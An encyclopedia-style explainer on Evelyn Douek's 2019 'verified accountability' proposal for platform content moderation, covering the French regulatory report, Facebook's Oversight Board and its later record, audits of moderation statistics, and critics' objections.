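# Evelyn Douek's "Verified Accountability" proposal for content moderation

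## What problem did Douek set out to solve?

Content moderation means making and enforcing rules about what people may post on an online platform and how widely the platform shows each post. Companies such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter do this for very large numbers of users, mostly under their own rules. Under Douek's "verified accountability" proposal, platforms would keep writing and applying their own speech rules, in public view and under internal oversight. Governments would require that oversight and check that the companies do what they say.

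Evelyn Douek, who proposed Verified Accountability, teaches and writes about freedom of speech and internet regulation at Stanford Law School. She trained as a lawyer in Australia, published the idea in 2019, and completed a doctorate at Harvard in 2022.

Douek's *Verified Accountability* is paper no. 1903 in the Aegis series of the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. The legal affairs site Lawfare posted it on September 18, 2019, during the "techlash", the public anger at large technology companies that had built up over the previous few years.

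### Why private control looked illegitimate

By 2019, a few companies wrote the speech rules for some of the most important channels of public information. They also enforced those rules, ranked and removed posts, and settled the resulting disputes. The French government's *Creating a French framework to make social media platforms more accountable* (2019) objected that the companies drafted their own terms of use, decided how far those terms bound them, changed them without public formality, and reported on them as they saw fit.

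Douek gives examples of what this produced. Facebook disclosed only in comments to the press that it exempted governments from its usual rules. It then applied the exemption unevenly, censoring politicians in Australia but not in the United States. When a journalist complained of harassment by a YouTube creator, YouTube answered in abrupt tweets and seemed to keep reversing its position.

Critics called such decisions illegitimate. Douek follows the legal scholar Richard Fallon in treating a decision as legitimate if it deserves respect even where reasonable people disagree about the result. Decisions that look arbitrary and come without reasons fail that standard, even when they are correct.

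Why a private company should care about legitimacy is less obvious, since its users can leave. Part of Douek's answer is commercial. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy management, had written that a big social media company has business reasons to care what the world thinks of its speech rules. Academics whom Facebook commissioned to study its reporting similarly said that disgruntled users open extra accounts to get around the rules, or look for another site. This explains why a company would want some public respect, but not why it would accept limits that cost it money. Douek notes that there is no reason to assume that legitimacy and profit rise together.

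### Why US constitutional law does not reach platforms

Under the state action doctrine, constitutional rights restrain the government and those who act under its authority. Facebook therefore does not ordinarily violate users' First Amendment rights when it deletes their posts, though some users say it does.

The Supreme Court had restated the point in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, three months before Douek's essay appeared. New York City had designated a private nonprofit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. Two producers made a documentary critical of the nonprofit, which suspended one of them, DeeDee Halleck, from the channels. Both producers sued. A district court dismissed their claim, but an appeals court revived it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 on June 17, 2019, that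 the nonprofit was not a state actor.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion turned on whether government has traditionally and exclusively performed the function in question. Running public access channels did not qualify. In a passage that Goldman (2019) quotes in *Private Publishers Aren’t State Actors*, Kavanaugh pointed to grocery stores with community bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open mic nights, and concluded that "merely hosting speech by others is not a traditional, exclusive public function". (Douek's essay misquotes the rest of that sentence, printing "public entities" where the Court wrote "private entities".)

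The law on platforms was less doubtful than the close vote makes it look. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck (2019)*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the channels were a public forum and that New York could not escape the First Amendment by contracting out their administration. A social network has no such contract with a city, and Douek found little sympathy in the dissent for constitutional claims against platforms. The ruling had academic critics, including the law professor Genevieve Lakier, who described it in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* as a win for property over speech.

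Douek sees the doctrine as reflecting an ethos that treats government as the main threat to liberty and leaves private actors free to keep their reasons to themselves. Many other legal systems give rights "horizontal effect", which means that rights also apply between private parties. The United Nations similarly holds, in its widely supported but non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, that companies should avoid infringing human rights. A global platform therefore meets many governments and users who expect it to answer publicly for its power, regardless of how American courts rule.

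European law had also begun to make companies judge speech. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, exposed platforms to large fines if they failed to remove certain illegal content within short deadlines. Under Europe's right to be forgotten, search engines must judge what information about a person is in the public interest. Companies that make such rulings on the state's behalf find it harder to describe moderation as purely their own affair.

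### What makes speech hard to regulate

Douek argues that governments should not take over content moderation, and her argument starts from the nature of the right to free speech.

Laws aimed at gatekeepers usually try to prevent misconduct by making intermediaries liable if they fail to keep wrongdoers out. Douek, following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, says speech is different because society wants to encourage it as well as shield it from the state. A law that punishes a platform for every unlawful post it misses can do harm even when it gets unlawful posts removed, because a cautious platform will delete lawful posts too. The French officials feared that purely punitive laws would cause this over-moderation.

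American courts guard against such chilling effects by requiring restrictions on speech to be clear in advance. But people disagree about the limits of free speech, countries set them differently, and much depends on context. Douek gives the example of a racial slur, which may carry a very different risk of imminent danger in a Western democracy than in a society with widespread ethnic violence. The rules therefore have to be precise enough to warn speakers and flexible enough to fit each setting.

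Rights also conflict more often in speech cases than in others. Leaving hateful expression up undermines its targets' dignity and equality, while removing it restricts the speaker's liberty. Douek infers that no one should decide such conflicts unilaterally and without explanation. Companies are poorly equipped to weigh some of the interests involved, such as national security and public safety. But they may legitimately pursue aims that no government could. A knitting website, for example, may reject political content that does not suit it.

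Governments that regulate political speech may also be trying to protect their own power, so a law that curbs private power over speech can give the state a dangerous tool. American doctrine reflects deep distrust of the government's motives in this area, and Douek finds similar concerns in other legal traditions.

Each decision also affects more people than the speaker and the platform. The public values free speech for its benefits to society and fears its wider harms, so Douek rejects some models borrowed from commerce. An online marketplace can use software to settle a dispute over whether a product matched its description. But someone who contests a deletion is challenging a rule that applies to everyone, and even when software gets the answer right, it cannot explain it in a way the loser will accept. Closed-door negotiations may help companies and campaigners clean up a supply chain,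 but Douek considers secrecy itself a failing when the decisions are about speech.

### Why government rules would leave most hard cases open

Douek accepts that governments can set broad outer bounds, but she gives three reasons why those bounds will not resolve most of the hard cases platforms face in liberal democracies.

Platforms restrict far more than a state may. Some of these restrictions are routine maintenance. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts and 1.8 billion pieces of content that broke its spam rules. Others are business choices, such as banning adult content or keeping politics out of a community.

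Content moderation also moves too fast and on too large a scale for public administration. In its *Draft Charter* (2019) for a planned appeals body, Facebook reported making millions of decisions every week. Douek adds that memes and coded language change by the day or even the hour.

Douek also thinks that so much government involvement would conflict with the democratic purposes of free expression, even if a constitution allowed such control and the state had the capacity for it.

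These three arguments differ in strength. The argument from scale shows that officials could not decide every case, but it doesn't settle who should write the standards. Under NetzDG, for example, companies applied a public standard. The argument about private restrictions works well for spam and house rules but less well for threats or incitement, where much public law already applies. The argument from democratic purpose is the strongest, though it is a stronger objection to decisions by ministers than to decisions by judges. The French officials made the same distinction and left courts to decide whether individual posts were lawful.

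Douek concedes that not all of these difficulties are unique to speech and rests her case on their combination. Most of them occur elsewhere. Privacy disputes also involve conflicting rights, judges in many fields apply contested standards to particular facts, and Douek says that every system of procedural justice can face trade-offs between accuracy in one case and accuracy overall.

The French officials give another reason for doubt, because they took their model from banking. A bank supervisor who polices money laundering steps in when a bank has failed to adopt a required safeguard, whether or not any dirty money passed through. The officials thought a regulator could supervise social networks in the same way. If that method also works for social networks, speech is not an entirely special case.

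Governments have a motive to interfere with speech that they mostly lack in banking, because a government can easily benefit when a particular critic falls silent but seldom when a bank misses a particular launderer. The French officials acknowledged the suspicion that public authorities would manipulate information, called it inherent to the industry, and asked for special precautions. "Unusually hard" is therefore the better-supported description. It is also enough for Douek, who needs only to show that governments should regulate the process by which companies make and apply speech rules and stay out of the substance of those rules.

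Keeping to that line may be difficult in practice, because governments can change what a platform forbids without passing a law. According to a footnote in the French report, Facebook acknowledged that, under political pressure, it had widened its rules to protect refugees from hate speech.

### The French report of May 2019

Douek drew on two models, one of which, the French report, was her model for the government's role. The report grew out of an agreement between Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and the French president. Officials from several ministries and regulators worked with Facebook in Paris, Dublin and Barcelona in January and February 2019, but saw no truly confidential information.

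Douek concluded that self-regulation, meaning rules and oversight that a company sets for itself, had produced varied and flexible tools worth building on. But it lacked credibility, because outsiders could not corroborate anything the companies reported. Each user saw only a small, personalised part of the service, so critics could point to individual failures but could not show that the whole system was failing.

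The officials proposed a law that would require the largest platforms to disclose how they rank and moderate content, and would place on them a duty of care toward their users. It would automatically cover any service whose monthly users passed a threshold, set somewhere between 10 and 20 percent of a country's population. An independent authority would inspect the platforms' systems, with access to their algorithms, and could fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. The officials took that figure from European data protection law and did no separate work on it. The authority would have no say over individual posts, and platforms would remain free to write their own terms.

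ARTICLE 19 (2019), a free-expression group, praised the emphasis on accountability but urged the French government not to entrench private censorship or strengthen the major companies' dominance. The worry about dominance was hard to dismiss, because the officials had not studied how their scheme would affect competition.

### Facebook's planned Oversight Board

Douek looked to Facebook for the platforms' part. Zuckerberg had suggested a body "almost like a Supreme Court" in an interview about a year and a half earlier, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Facebook Supreme Court will see you now* (2019). Douek worked from the draft charter Facebook issued in January 2019, noting that the public details were still very general. Facebook released the final version, its *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), on September 17, the day before Lawfare posted the essay.

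| | Draft, January 2019 | Final charter, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 40 experts | At least 11 members, probably 40 |
| First members | Facebook chooses them | Facebook chooses co-chairs, who choose the rest jointly with Facebook; trustees appoint them |
| Terms | Three years, renewable once | Three years, for at most three terms |
| Funding | Facebook, possibly through a separate entity | A trust that Facebook funds, with trustees whom Facebook appoints |
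| Removal | Facebook, if a member violates the terms of appointment | Trustees, for breaches of a code of conduct but not for content decisions |

In both versions, Facebook would have to follow the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, and the board would publish its reasons. The board's policy advice would not be binding. Under the final charter, Facebook would extend a ruling to identical posts in a parallel context only if it found this technically and operationally feasible. Users and Facebook could both refer disputes, and the board would generally choose which to hear. It would have to decline any case where its decision could lead to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions.

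The members' independence was contentious. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that some people the company consulted wanted unpaid members because "he who pays the piper calls the tune". Most preferred fixed pay, and Facebook responded by setting up the trust. This put some distance between the company and the members' salaries, but Facebook still supplied the money and picked the trustees.

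The board was also clearly too small for the scale of moderation, with about 40 people against millions of decisions a week. *Facebook's 'Oversight Board'* (Douek, 2019), a longer companion article, had already accepted that the board would hear too few cases to satisfy demands for due process, meaning the notice, reasons and chance to appeal owed to each affected user. Douek expected the board's value to come from exposing weak policies and reasoning publicly about disputed ones.

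The backers of Douek's two models also supported each other's plans. The French officials, whose study depended on Facebook's voluntary cooperation, listed the planned board among the company's promising steps. Zuckerberg wanted the French plan to serve as a model for Europe, the NZ Herald reported, and Douek cited that plan in support of board-style oversight. Agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than if they had arisen separately. Douek saw the risk, writing that whether such an exchange amounts to "regulatory capture or a virtuous cycle" depends on ensuring that the resulting self-regulation is effective. In September 2019 the board had not yet heard a case, and no law required Facebook to go through with it.

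## How would verified accountability work?

Douek's model lets platforms set their own speech rules and has governments regulate how they enforce them. Each platform would publish its rules and set up an internal body to hear appeals. Governments could require platforms to disclose the basis for their decisions, and could have the disclosures and the internal oversight audited. The largest platforms would have to show that their moderation follows their published rules.

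Douek would let a platform adopt partisan rules or ban politics altogether, as long as it makes its values public. For example, a knitting site that announced a ban on campaign posts would pass if it enforced the ban evenly, but fail if it removed only one party's posts. The regulator would not need to decide whether the ban was a good idea.

In the finished model, the law would back what the essay's subtitle calls self-regulation. Companies could choose their own rules, but they would have to disclose them and accept oversight. The schemes Douek described were still voluntary in 2019, and Douek acknowledged that platforms might yet reassert a right to run their businesses as they pleased.

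### What an appeals body adds

Douek describes an ideal appeals body rather than Facebook's planned board. Its members are independent of the company's business side. They hear appeals and publish their decisions, and the company then applies each decision throughout its system.

Such a body can correct rules that work badly. The people who write a platform's rules work under time pressure and cannot foresee every case. Changing a rule also takes effort, so when staff disagree the existing rule tends to survive. Douek's example is "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack. Facebook removed it under rules written without such a picture in mind. The company admitted its mistake and promised to rewrite the rules only after it had censored a well-known author and the press and politicians had taken up the author's cause. By then it had probably removed the photograph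 thousands of times.

An appeals body might have heard the case sooner, brought by someone less famous. It might also have missed the case, since it can hear only a tiny share of complaints. Douek accepts that much depends on who can bring cases and how the body chooses among them.

The other main benefit is public reasoning. Twitter suspended David Neiwert for using the cover of his book about the alt-right as a profile picture, because it showed Ku Klux Klan hoods. Company representatives explained that they allowed no such images in profile pictures, which the site displays prominently. Neiwert still thought the decision was wrong but agreed to change the picture. The case is good evidence for giving explanations but weaker evidence for a formal appeals body, because Neiwert was persuaded in a private conversation.

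Explanations do not always win people over, at least at first. When a video slowed down to make the politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk spread online, a Facebook executive explained on national television why the company had left it up. YouTube quietly took the video down, yet Facebook drew most of the anger. Douek replies that legitimacy is about how the system works over the long term, which is reasonable but makes the benefit of explaining decisions harder to test.

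Douek also expects published decisions to make a community's norms visible, and the researcher J. Nathan Matias found that visible rules substantially increase compliance. A company under pressure can hand a controversial decision to an independent body, whose members can protect an unpopular speaker from a majority that wants the platform to act.

Finally, the body can explain decisions about politicians' posts. Twitter had recently published criteria for deciding whether to leave up officials' tweets that broke its rules, including how immediate and severe the potential harm was. People could still disagree about how these criteria apply to a leader who threatens nuclear war, so Douek wants the reasons for decisions published too.

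### What it cannot do

Many critics wanted much more than this. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards from civil society groups, call for reasons and a meaningful appeal whenever a platform removes a post or suspends an account. Douek uses Facebook's figures for the first quarter of 2019 to show what that would involve:

| Facebook, January to March 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Fake accounts removed | 2.2 billion |
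| Pieces of spam removed | 1.8 billion |
| Appeals against spam decisions | 20.8 million, or about 231,000 a day |
| Appeals about content of all kinds | nearly 25 million |

Douek concludes that giving reasons in every case would overload even a vastly expanded workforce, but the figures don't clearly support so broad a claim. Without spam, which accounted for more than four-fifths of the appeals, roughly 45,000 a day remain. That is far too many for a board of 40 people, but not obviously too many for the staff of a company that makes millions of moderation decisions a week. Douek concedes that Facebook could afford to give users more procedural protection, and suggests that spam may deserve less of it than other categories.

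How much process a user should get depends on the kind of case. Douek borrows a test from American constitutional law, which weighs the interests at stake, the probable value of an extra safeguard and the burden it would impose. Users appeal findings of hate speech and bullying far more often than other findings, perhaps because those decisions are harder or because the accusation hurts more. Either reason could justify a fuller hearing.

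A harmful post can spread within minutes, but removing posts faster leads to more mistakes. Douek suggests that a platform might knowingly accept wrongly removing more videos of shooting games if its software caught footage of real attacks more reliably.

Full transparency is also unattainable, and sometimes undesirable. Publishing every removed post would give hateful messages a new audience and could expose the people they targeted. In right-to-be-forgotten cases, it would defeat the purpose of the removal. An appeals body can explain a few difficult decisions, but the public has to rely on tests of the whole system for the rest. Those tests would need to cover more than removals, because Facebook also reduced the distribution of some posts without deleting them and did not publish how many.

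An appeals body also cannot settle what the world's speech norms should be. Douek doubts that any private company could create one credible enough to do so. The body's members can explain why the same rule should apply differently in different societies. They can also draw attention to a government demand that conflicts with human rights, but they cannot order the company to break the law.

### Checking one claim

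Facebook reported removing a record four million posts for hate speech from January to March 2019 and credited better detection. Douek objects that outsiders could not confirm the number or whether the posts met Facebook's own definition of hate speech. She calls such figures "transparency theater", disclosure that looks open but that outsiders cannot check or understand.

The total was ambiguous even if Facebook had counted correctly. Rosen (2019) explained in *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards*, Facebook's announcement of the figures, that such counts reflect both how much violating content people post and how well the company finds it. A record number of removals could therefore result from better detection or more hate speech.

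To see what verification could add, suppose an auditor draws 1,000 posts at random from the four million. Trained reviewers apply Facebook's published definition and agree with 900 of the removals. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is about 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. Across all four million posts, that implies between 320,000 and 480,000 wrongful removals in three months.

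This would be useful to know, but it would provide no information about the hate speech Facebook missed, because the sample includes only posts that Facebook removed. At 90 percent precision, about 3.6 million of the removals would be correct. Facebook would have caught 80 percent of all hateful posts if another 900,000 stayed up, but only 10 percent if 32.4 million did.

Facebook's other headline figure has the same limitation, because it is also a percentage of removals. Rosen reported that the company had found 65 percent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, up from 24 percent just over a year earlier.

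To estimate what moderation missed, an auditor has to sample the posts that people still see. Facebook already did this for some categories and called the result prevalence. It estimated that out of every 10,000 content views, 11 to 14 were of content that broke its rules on nudity and sexual activity, and about 25 were of content that broke its rules on graphic violence. It had no such figure for hate speech. BuzzFeed News' *There's So Much More Garbage On Facebook Than You Even Realize* reported that the company said it could not share one yet.

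Facebook had asked outside academics, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, to review its statistics. In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, also published by Facebook, Plumb (2019) reported that the group considered the company's accuracy checks well designed, "if executed as described". The group had assessed the method, and its approval depended on Facebook following it. The group also recommended that Facebook publish figures on the accuracy of its enforcement, the kind of figures the hypothetical sample would provide.

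### The civil rights audit

Douek's real-world example of outside checking is Facebook's civil rights audit. Laura Murphy, a civil rights advocate and former director at the American Civil Liberties Union, began leading the audit in May 2018 at Facebook's invitation, with a team from the law firm Relman, Dane & Colfax. Murphy first interviewed more than 90 civil rights organisations about their concerns. Facebook (2019) published the team's second report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit – Progress Report*, on June 30, less than three months before Douek's essay appeared.

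The auditors watched reviewers at work and looked into a frequent complaint that Facebook deleted posts condemning hate speech as if they were hate speech. They examined a sample of posts that Facebook had wrongly removed and later restored. According to Douek (2019), in *Facebook Releases Civil Rights Audit Progress Report*, the auditors then suggested showing reviewers more of a post's context and training them specifically on hate speech. They also found that reviewers decided whether to remove a post before answering questions about it, and recommended reversing the order. Douek thought Facebook's failure to take such simple steps without outside review revealed fundamental weaknesses.

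The audit is good evidence that outsiders with access can find faults and propose workable remedies, but much weaker evidence that they can verify a company's claims. The sample contained only known mistakes, so the auditors could not tell from it how often Facebook made them. On some points they had to rely on the company's word. Facebook's report uses the phrase "The Auditors have been told" to introduce its account of how the company finds hate speech, and it attributes the 65 percent figure to Facebook.

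The auditors also advised on the substance of the rules, not only on procedure. They helped to bring about a ban on praise for white nationalism, then called the ban too narrow because it covered only posts that used the terms "white nationalism" or "white separatism". Such advice is unremarkable from auditors a company has invited, but if a government's auditors gave it, the state would be influencing the substance of speech rules, which Douek's model is meant to prevent.

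### What the essay leaves open

Douek sets aside two large questions. The first is which platforms the law should cover. In a footnote, Douek warns that heavy duties could entrench the dominant companies by burdening smaller ones, and limits the discussion to "major and systemically important platforms", while admitting that this category may be hard to define. The second is what form the wider system of governance should take. Douek says in another footnote that an appeals body can work only as part of such a system, but that the system's form is beyond the paper's scope.

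The essay does not settle who should do the auditing either. It refers variously to internal quality control, independent auditors, and company audits that the law enforces and verifies. These arrangements differ greatly in independence. Members of Facebook's data advisory group, for instance, were not employees, but the company did pay them. Princeton's public affairs school described such payment as standard for technology companies' scientific advisory boards (Princeton SPIA, 2019).

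An auditor would also need a standard. Douek asks for "an acceptable level of consistency" without specifying the level. Precision of 90 percent might be tolerable for spam but alarming for political speech. A regulator that set the figure would be deciding how many lawful posts a platform may wrongly delete to catch unlawful ones, which comes close to deciding the substance of moderation.

The essay names no penalty for failing an audit, although the French officials had proposed fines. The civil rights audit of Facebook carried no penalty either. When it ended in 2020, its recommendations were not binding and no formal system held Facebook to its findings, according to PBS's *Facebook civil rights audit finds serious setbacks marred progress*. European legislators later answered several of these questions when they made audits compulsory.

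### Who governs?

Some critics think the model addresses the wrong problem, because it checks how a company uses its power over speech but leaves that power with the company.

In *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance*, a paper drafted in 2020, Haggart and Iglesias Keller borrow a framework from European Union studies. It distinguishes input legitimacy (whether the people affected have a say in the rules), throughput legitimacy (whether the process is open, accountable and effective) and output legitimacy (whether the results work and fit people's values). They argue that a good process adds little without input and output legitimacy, but a bad one can discredit everything.

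They tested Facebook's Oversight Board, using Douek's companion article about it rather than *Verified Accountability*. The Board's strongest claim was to a fair process. Facebook had consulted 650 people at workshops and 1,206 through an online questionnaire, but it had about 2.5 billion users. They concluded that "Facebook is still clearly in charge" of making the rules.

In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) extends the objection to cover government checks. Monteiro mainly criticizes Douek's later work but also cites the 2019 essay as an example of regulating process instead of substance. If regulators hold platforms only to their own promises, platforms have a reason to make vaguer promises, as companies have done in their privacy policies. Where a rule has several plausible readings, the regulator must either defer to the company or choose between competing values. Monteiro reads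 the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* as barring regulators from choosing between values. On this view, such checks can at most make a company's power less arbitrary. Monteiro would instead give user communities primary authority over content rules and leave platforms with a limited list of powers.

Vague rules are a serious problem for any audit based on samples. The vaguer a rule is, the more removals a reviewer has to accept as consistent with it. A company could raise its score from 90 percent to 99 percent by making its definition of hate speech vaguer, without moderating any better.

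Douek's essay suggests a reply. She writes that restrictions on speech should be clear in advance, and a law could require clarity without dictating what the rules are. A company that weakened a rule would have to do so in public and might later have to defend the change before its own appeals body. Douek also cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people judge an authority's legitimacy more by how fairly it treats them than by whether they get their way. That finding gives process more weight than Haggart and Iglesias Keller do. But Tyler's research deals largely with police and courts, which already have a public mandate, so it may not apply to a private company.

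Legal backing also adds legitimacy. Haggart and Iglesias Keller accept that unelected bodies can be legitimate when elected institutions create and can change them. A regulator set up by a legislature would meet that test, but Facebook's board on its own does not. The regulator's mandate could still be questioned. Moss (2025), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, argues that the expertise and close industry relations that help digital regulators do their job also distance them from democratic politics.

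Douek also defends the proposal by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Governments that write speech rules may use them to protect their own power, and majorities may silence unpopular speakers. Majorities could do the same under Monteiro's plan, since a community of users can be as intolerant as a company. Douek closes by suggesting that verified accountability "may only be the worst system except for all the rest", but the essay never examines self-government by users, which is one of the alternatives. Nor does this defence answer the critics' central point that a company could publish a bad rule, apply it faithfully, and would still pass the audit.

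## What did Meta's Oversight Board show, and how did Douek change her view?

The Oversight Board was a long trial of one half of Douek's proposal, the internal appeals body. It did not test the other half, legal backing, because no government required Meta to keep the Board or checked what the company told it. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced the first members in May 2020, and the Board issued its first decisions in January 2021. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, reviewed the Board's record up to the middle of 2023. She found that it had avoided capture by Meta, the failure most sceptics predicted, but had neglected much of the work its designers intended for it.

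### More independent than critics expected

Meta had committed $280 million to the Board's trust by 2022 and could not take the money back. This protected the members when they disagreed with Meta, which they soon did. In one of the first cases, Meta admitted that it had wrongly removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, restored the post, and argued that the Board had nothing left to decide. The Board rejected Meta's reading of the charter, which Meta had written, and ruled anyway.

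In a case about protests in Russia, the Board overturned a removal because it found that Facebook's rule did not comply with international human rights law. An audit that tested only whether Facebook followed its rules could have approved the removal. The case therefore partly addresses the objection that a company could apply a bad rule faithfully and escape criticism, but only for the few rules that come before the Board.

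The Board also sent Meta questions about each case, and its decisions revealed information that the company had never published: how Meta used a database of images that its software removes automatically, how it checked the quality of enforcement, and when it made exceptions for newsworthy posts.

Some of the reforms were substantial. After the Board asked for an outside examination of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine, Meta commissioned a human rights assessment from the advisory organisation BSR. BSR concluded that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta also agreed to tell users when it removed their posts at a government's informal request. Campaigners had raised both issues for years without success, which is good evidence that the Board had influence other outsiders lacked.

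By the end of 2023 the Board had made 251 recommendations, and Meta had declined 50. Many of the rest addressed obvious failings. For example, the Board had to ask Meta to translate its rules into Punjabi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. It also found that Meta had misplaced an internal policy exception for three years. Douek credits the Board with these fixes but doubts that they should have taken years and $280 million.

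Anyone could play a small part in the Board's process by commenting on a pending case. The Board received 9,666 comments on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, but only 245 across all its cases in the second half of 2023. Most comments came from wealthier and English-speaking regions. In two cases about gender identity and nudity, the Board explained how comments had influenced it, but it usually just summarised them.

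### Few decisions and thin reasons

In its first three years the Board decided 45 cases, which Douek considers low even for a body of just over 20 part-time members. It missed its own deadlines in almost every case. In 2023 the Board announced, without explaining why, that its ideal size was 26 members rather than the 40 originally planned.

The Board presented the volume of appeals as proof of public demand for its work. Compared with Meta's operations, that volume was small:

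| Meta in 2022 | Daily average |
|---|---|
| Pieces of content Meta acted on, last quarter | 35.6 million |
| Appeals to Meta, last quarter | 140,598 |
| Appeals to the Board, whole year | 3,537 |

Appeals to the Board equalled about 2.5 percent of appeals to Meta and about 0.01 percent of the content Meta acted on. (Douek's article gives the second figure as less than 0.0001 percent, which misplaces the decimal point by two places.)

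The Board's small caseload would matter less if its reasoning were good. The Board chose to apply a test that human rights law sets for governments, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear and accessible, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. But Meta, unlike a government, cannot imprison anyone, has business and speech interests of its own, and can use milder tools than deletion. In an early decision, the Board called clarifying Meta's human rights obligations its principal task, but Douek finds that it never seriously attempted this.

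Three decisions about warning screens, which users must click through to see violent content, illustrate the problem. In June 2022 the Board approved a screen over a video of a wounded person in Sudan, because viewers could still choose to watch. Five months later it rejected a screen over a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body in Ukraine. It cited the Sudan case but did not discuss it. In June 2023 it approved a screen over a video of Armenian prisoners of war and casualties, and briefly suggested that the Ukrainian image had been less graphic. The three decisions may be compatible, but they give moderators little guidance on when to use a screen.

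The Board could also be evasive when the stakes were highest. Facebook had suspended Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The Board upheld the initial restriction, criticised how Facebook had made its decision, and gave the company six months to decide again. In July 2022 Meta asked whether it should still remove false claims about COVID-19. Nine months later the Board told it to keep the policy for now and to reassess each of the 80 claims it was removing, which was close to the question Meta had asked. On nudity, the Board told Meta to write clear criteria that respected human rights but did not say what the criteria should be.

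Douek regards these answers as an abdication. That criticism is fairer in the COVID-19 case than in Trump's. Facebook's published penalties did not include indefinite suspension, and in her 2019 essay Douek wanted oversight to hold companies to their published rules. However, she had also hoped that an independent body would make controversial decisions instead of the company, and the Board returned the Trump decision to Facebook. The Board did not always avoid confrontation, though, and in June 2023 it called on Meta to suspend the accounts of Cambodia's prime minister.

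### What the Board could verify

The Board had little power to confirm what Meta told it. Meta fully answered 86 percent of the Board's questions in 2022, but the bylaws let the company refuse if it decided the Board did not reasonably need the information. The Board could not challenge a refusal or inspect Meta's systems.

The cross-check program exposed this weakness. Meta created it to check the quality of enforcement against prominent accounts by giving their posts extra review. By 2021, the program had grown to include millions of accounts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Douek quotes. Meta gave the Board a misleading description of the program when the Board considered Trump's suspension. The Board rebuked Meta for not being fully forthcoming only after journalists used leaked documents to reveal the program's true extent. Meta asked the Board to review cross-check in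 September 2021, and the Board published a critical opinion in December 2022.

The Board's work was useful here because it turned a scandal into a detailed public review and a list of proposed reforms. But the Board had been unable to detect the false picture. Meta had also given it wrong figures in the Trump case on how often the company used its exception for newsworthy posts. A body that must rely on the company's answers cannot certify that they are true, even if it can ask better questions than the public can.

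Meta also graded its own compliance. At first, if it responded to a recommendation by pointing to something it already did, it counted that as a commitment to act. After Douek criticised this, Meta added a separate category for work it already did, but its grading remained generous. When the Board asked Meta to invest more in digital literacy programs, Meta promised to continue rolling out its existing programs and classed the recommendation as fully implemented. Subtracting the 50 refusals from the 251 recommendations therefore does not show how much Meta reformed.

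The Board's own statistics needed similar care. It reported overturning Meta in 70 percent of its first-year decisions, but that figure overstates how often the two disagreed, because the Board counted a case as overturned even if Meta had already admitted a mistake. Meta reviewed each case again when the Board shortlisted it and often admitted a mistake, as it did in 32 of the 50 cases shortlisted in 2022. The Board picked those 50 cases from complaints, so they are not reliable evidence of how often Meta was wrong overall, including about posts that nobody appealed.

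Douek says the Board acted as a "glorified auditor" when it dealt with obvious failings. This is a criticism, since Meta had recruited judges and free speech scholars to settle hard questions of principle. It is also a little surprising, because her own proposal is built on auditing. Finding mistakes that a company has overlooked is useful, but the Board was poorly equipped to do it because it had no random samples, no right of access, and no engineers among its members.

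The Board mostly measured whether Meta had adopted its recommendations and seldom measured what happened next. It could report that Meta now gave users fuller explanations when it removed hate speech, but not whether those users understood the rules better or broke them less often. In early 2023 it published data showing that one of its recommendations had sent more posts to human reviewers. Douek objects that this is an improvement only if human review leads to better decisions. Even the direct reach of the Board's rulings was unknown, because neither the Board nor Meta published how many identical posts Meta had treated the same way.

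### From appeals to systems

By the time of this review, Douek had already moved away from appeals as the main remedy. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) attacked the common picture of moderation as an online court system, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users need ever more rights of appeal. She called the result "accountability theatre" and proposed thinking of moderation as mass administration, in which the important choices come before any individual case.

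The failures were familiar. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) describes how platforms enforcing a ban on mask advertisements blocked volunteers who made masks, and how an attempt to remove Holocaust denial also removed history videos. An appeal could restore one of those videos but would not change the settings or instructions that caused the removal.

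Suppose a company sets its software to remove posts more aggressively, and it wrongly removes 50,000 more posts a month. An appeals body that restores 20 of them has corrected 0.04 percent of the errors. A regulator can address all 50,000 by asking why the company changed the setting, what tests it ran and how many mistakes it expected. It can also examine the harmful posts that the old setting missed, which appeals against removals would never reveal.

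The draft that Waldman (2022) reviewed in *Shifting the Content Moderation Paradigm* would therefore have companies appoint officers responsible for moderation and separate the work from departments with conflicting interests. For instance, a team whose job is to keep politicians friendly should not also decide whether a politician's post breaks the rules. Companies would also have to release data and submit to audits of whole systems. The podcast STLR Conversations (2022) summarised the approach as treating platforms like bureaucratic agencies, subject to the standards of administrative law.

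Waldman admired the article but warned that its remedies, such as compliance officers and audits, can themselves end up being just for show, especially when managers decide what compliance means. A company could produce an impressive audit file without moderating any better.

The 2019 essay already covered much of this, including the limits of appeals and the need to test whole systems. Douek mainly changed her priorities. In 2019 she centred the design on the appeals body and its published reasons, with verification supporting them. In 2022 she put the company's organisation and the scrutiny of its systems first, and treated individual appeals as a small part of a much larger system.

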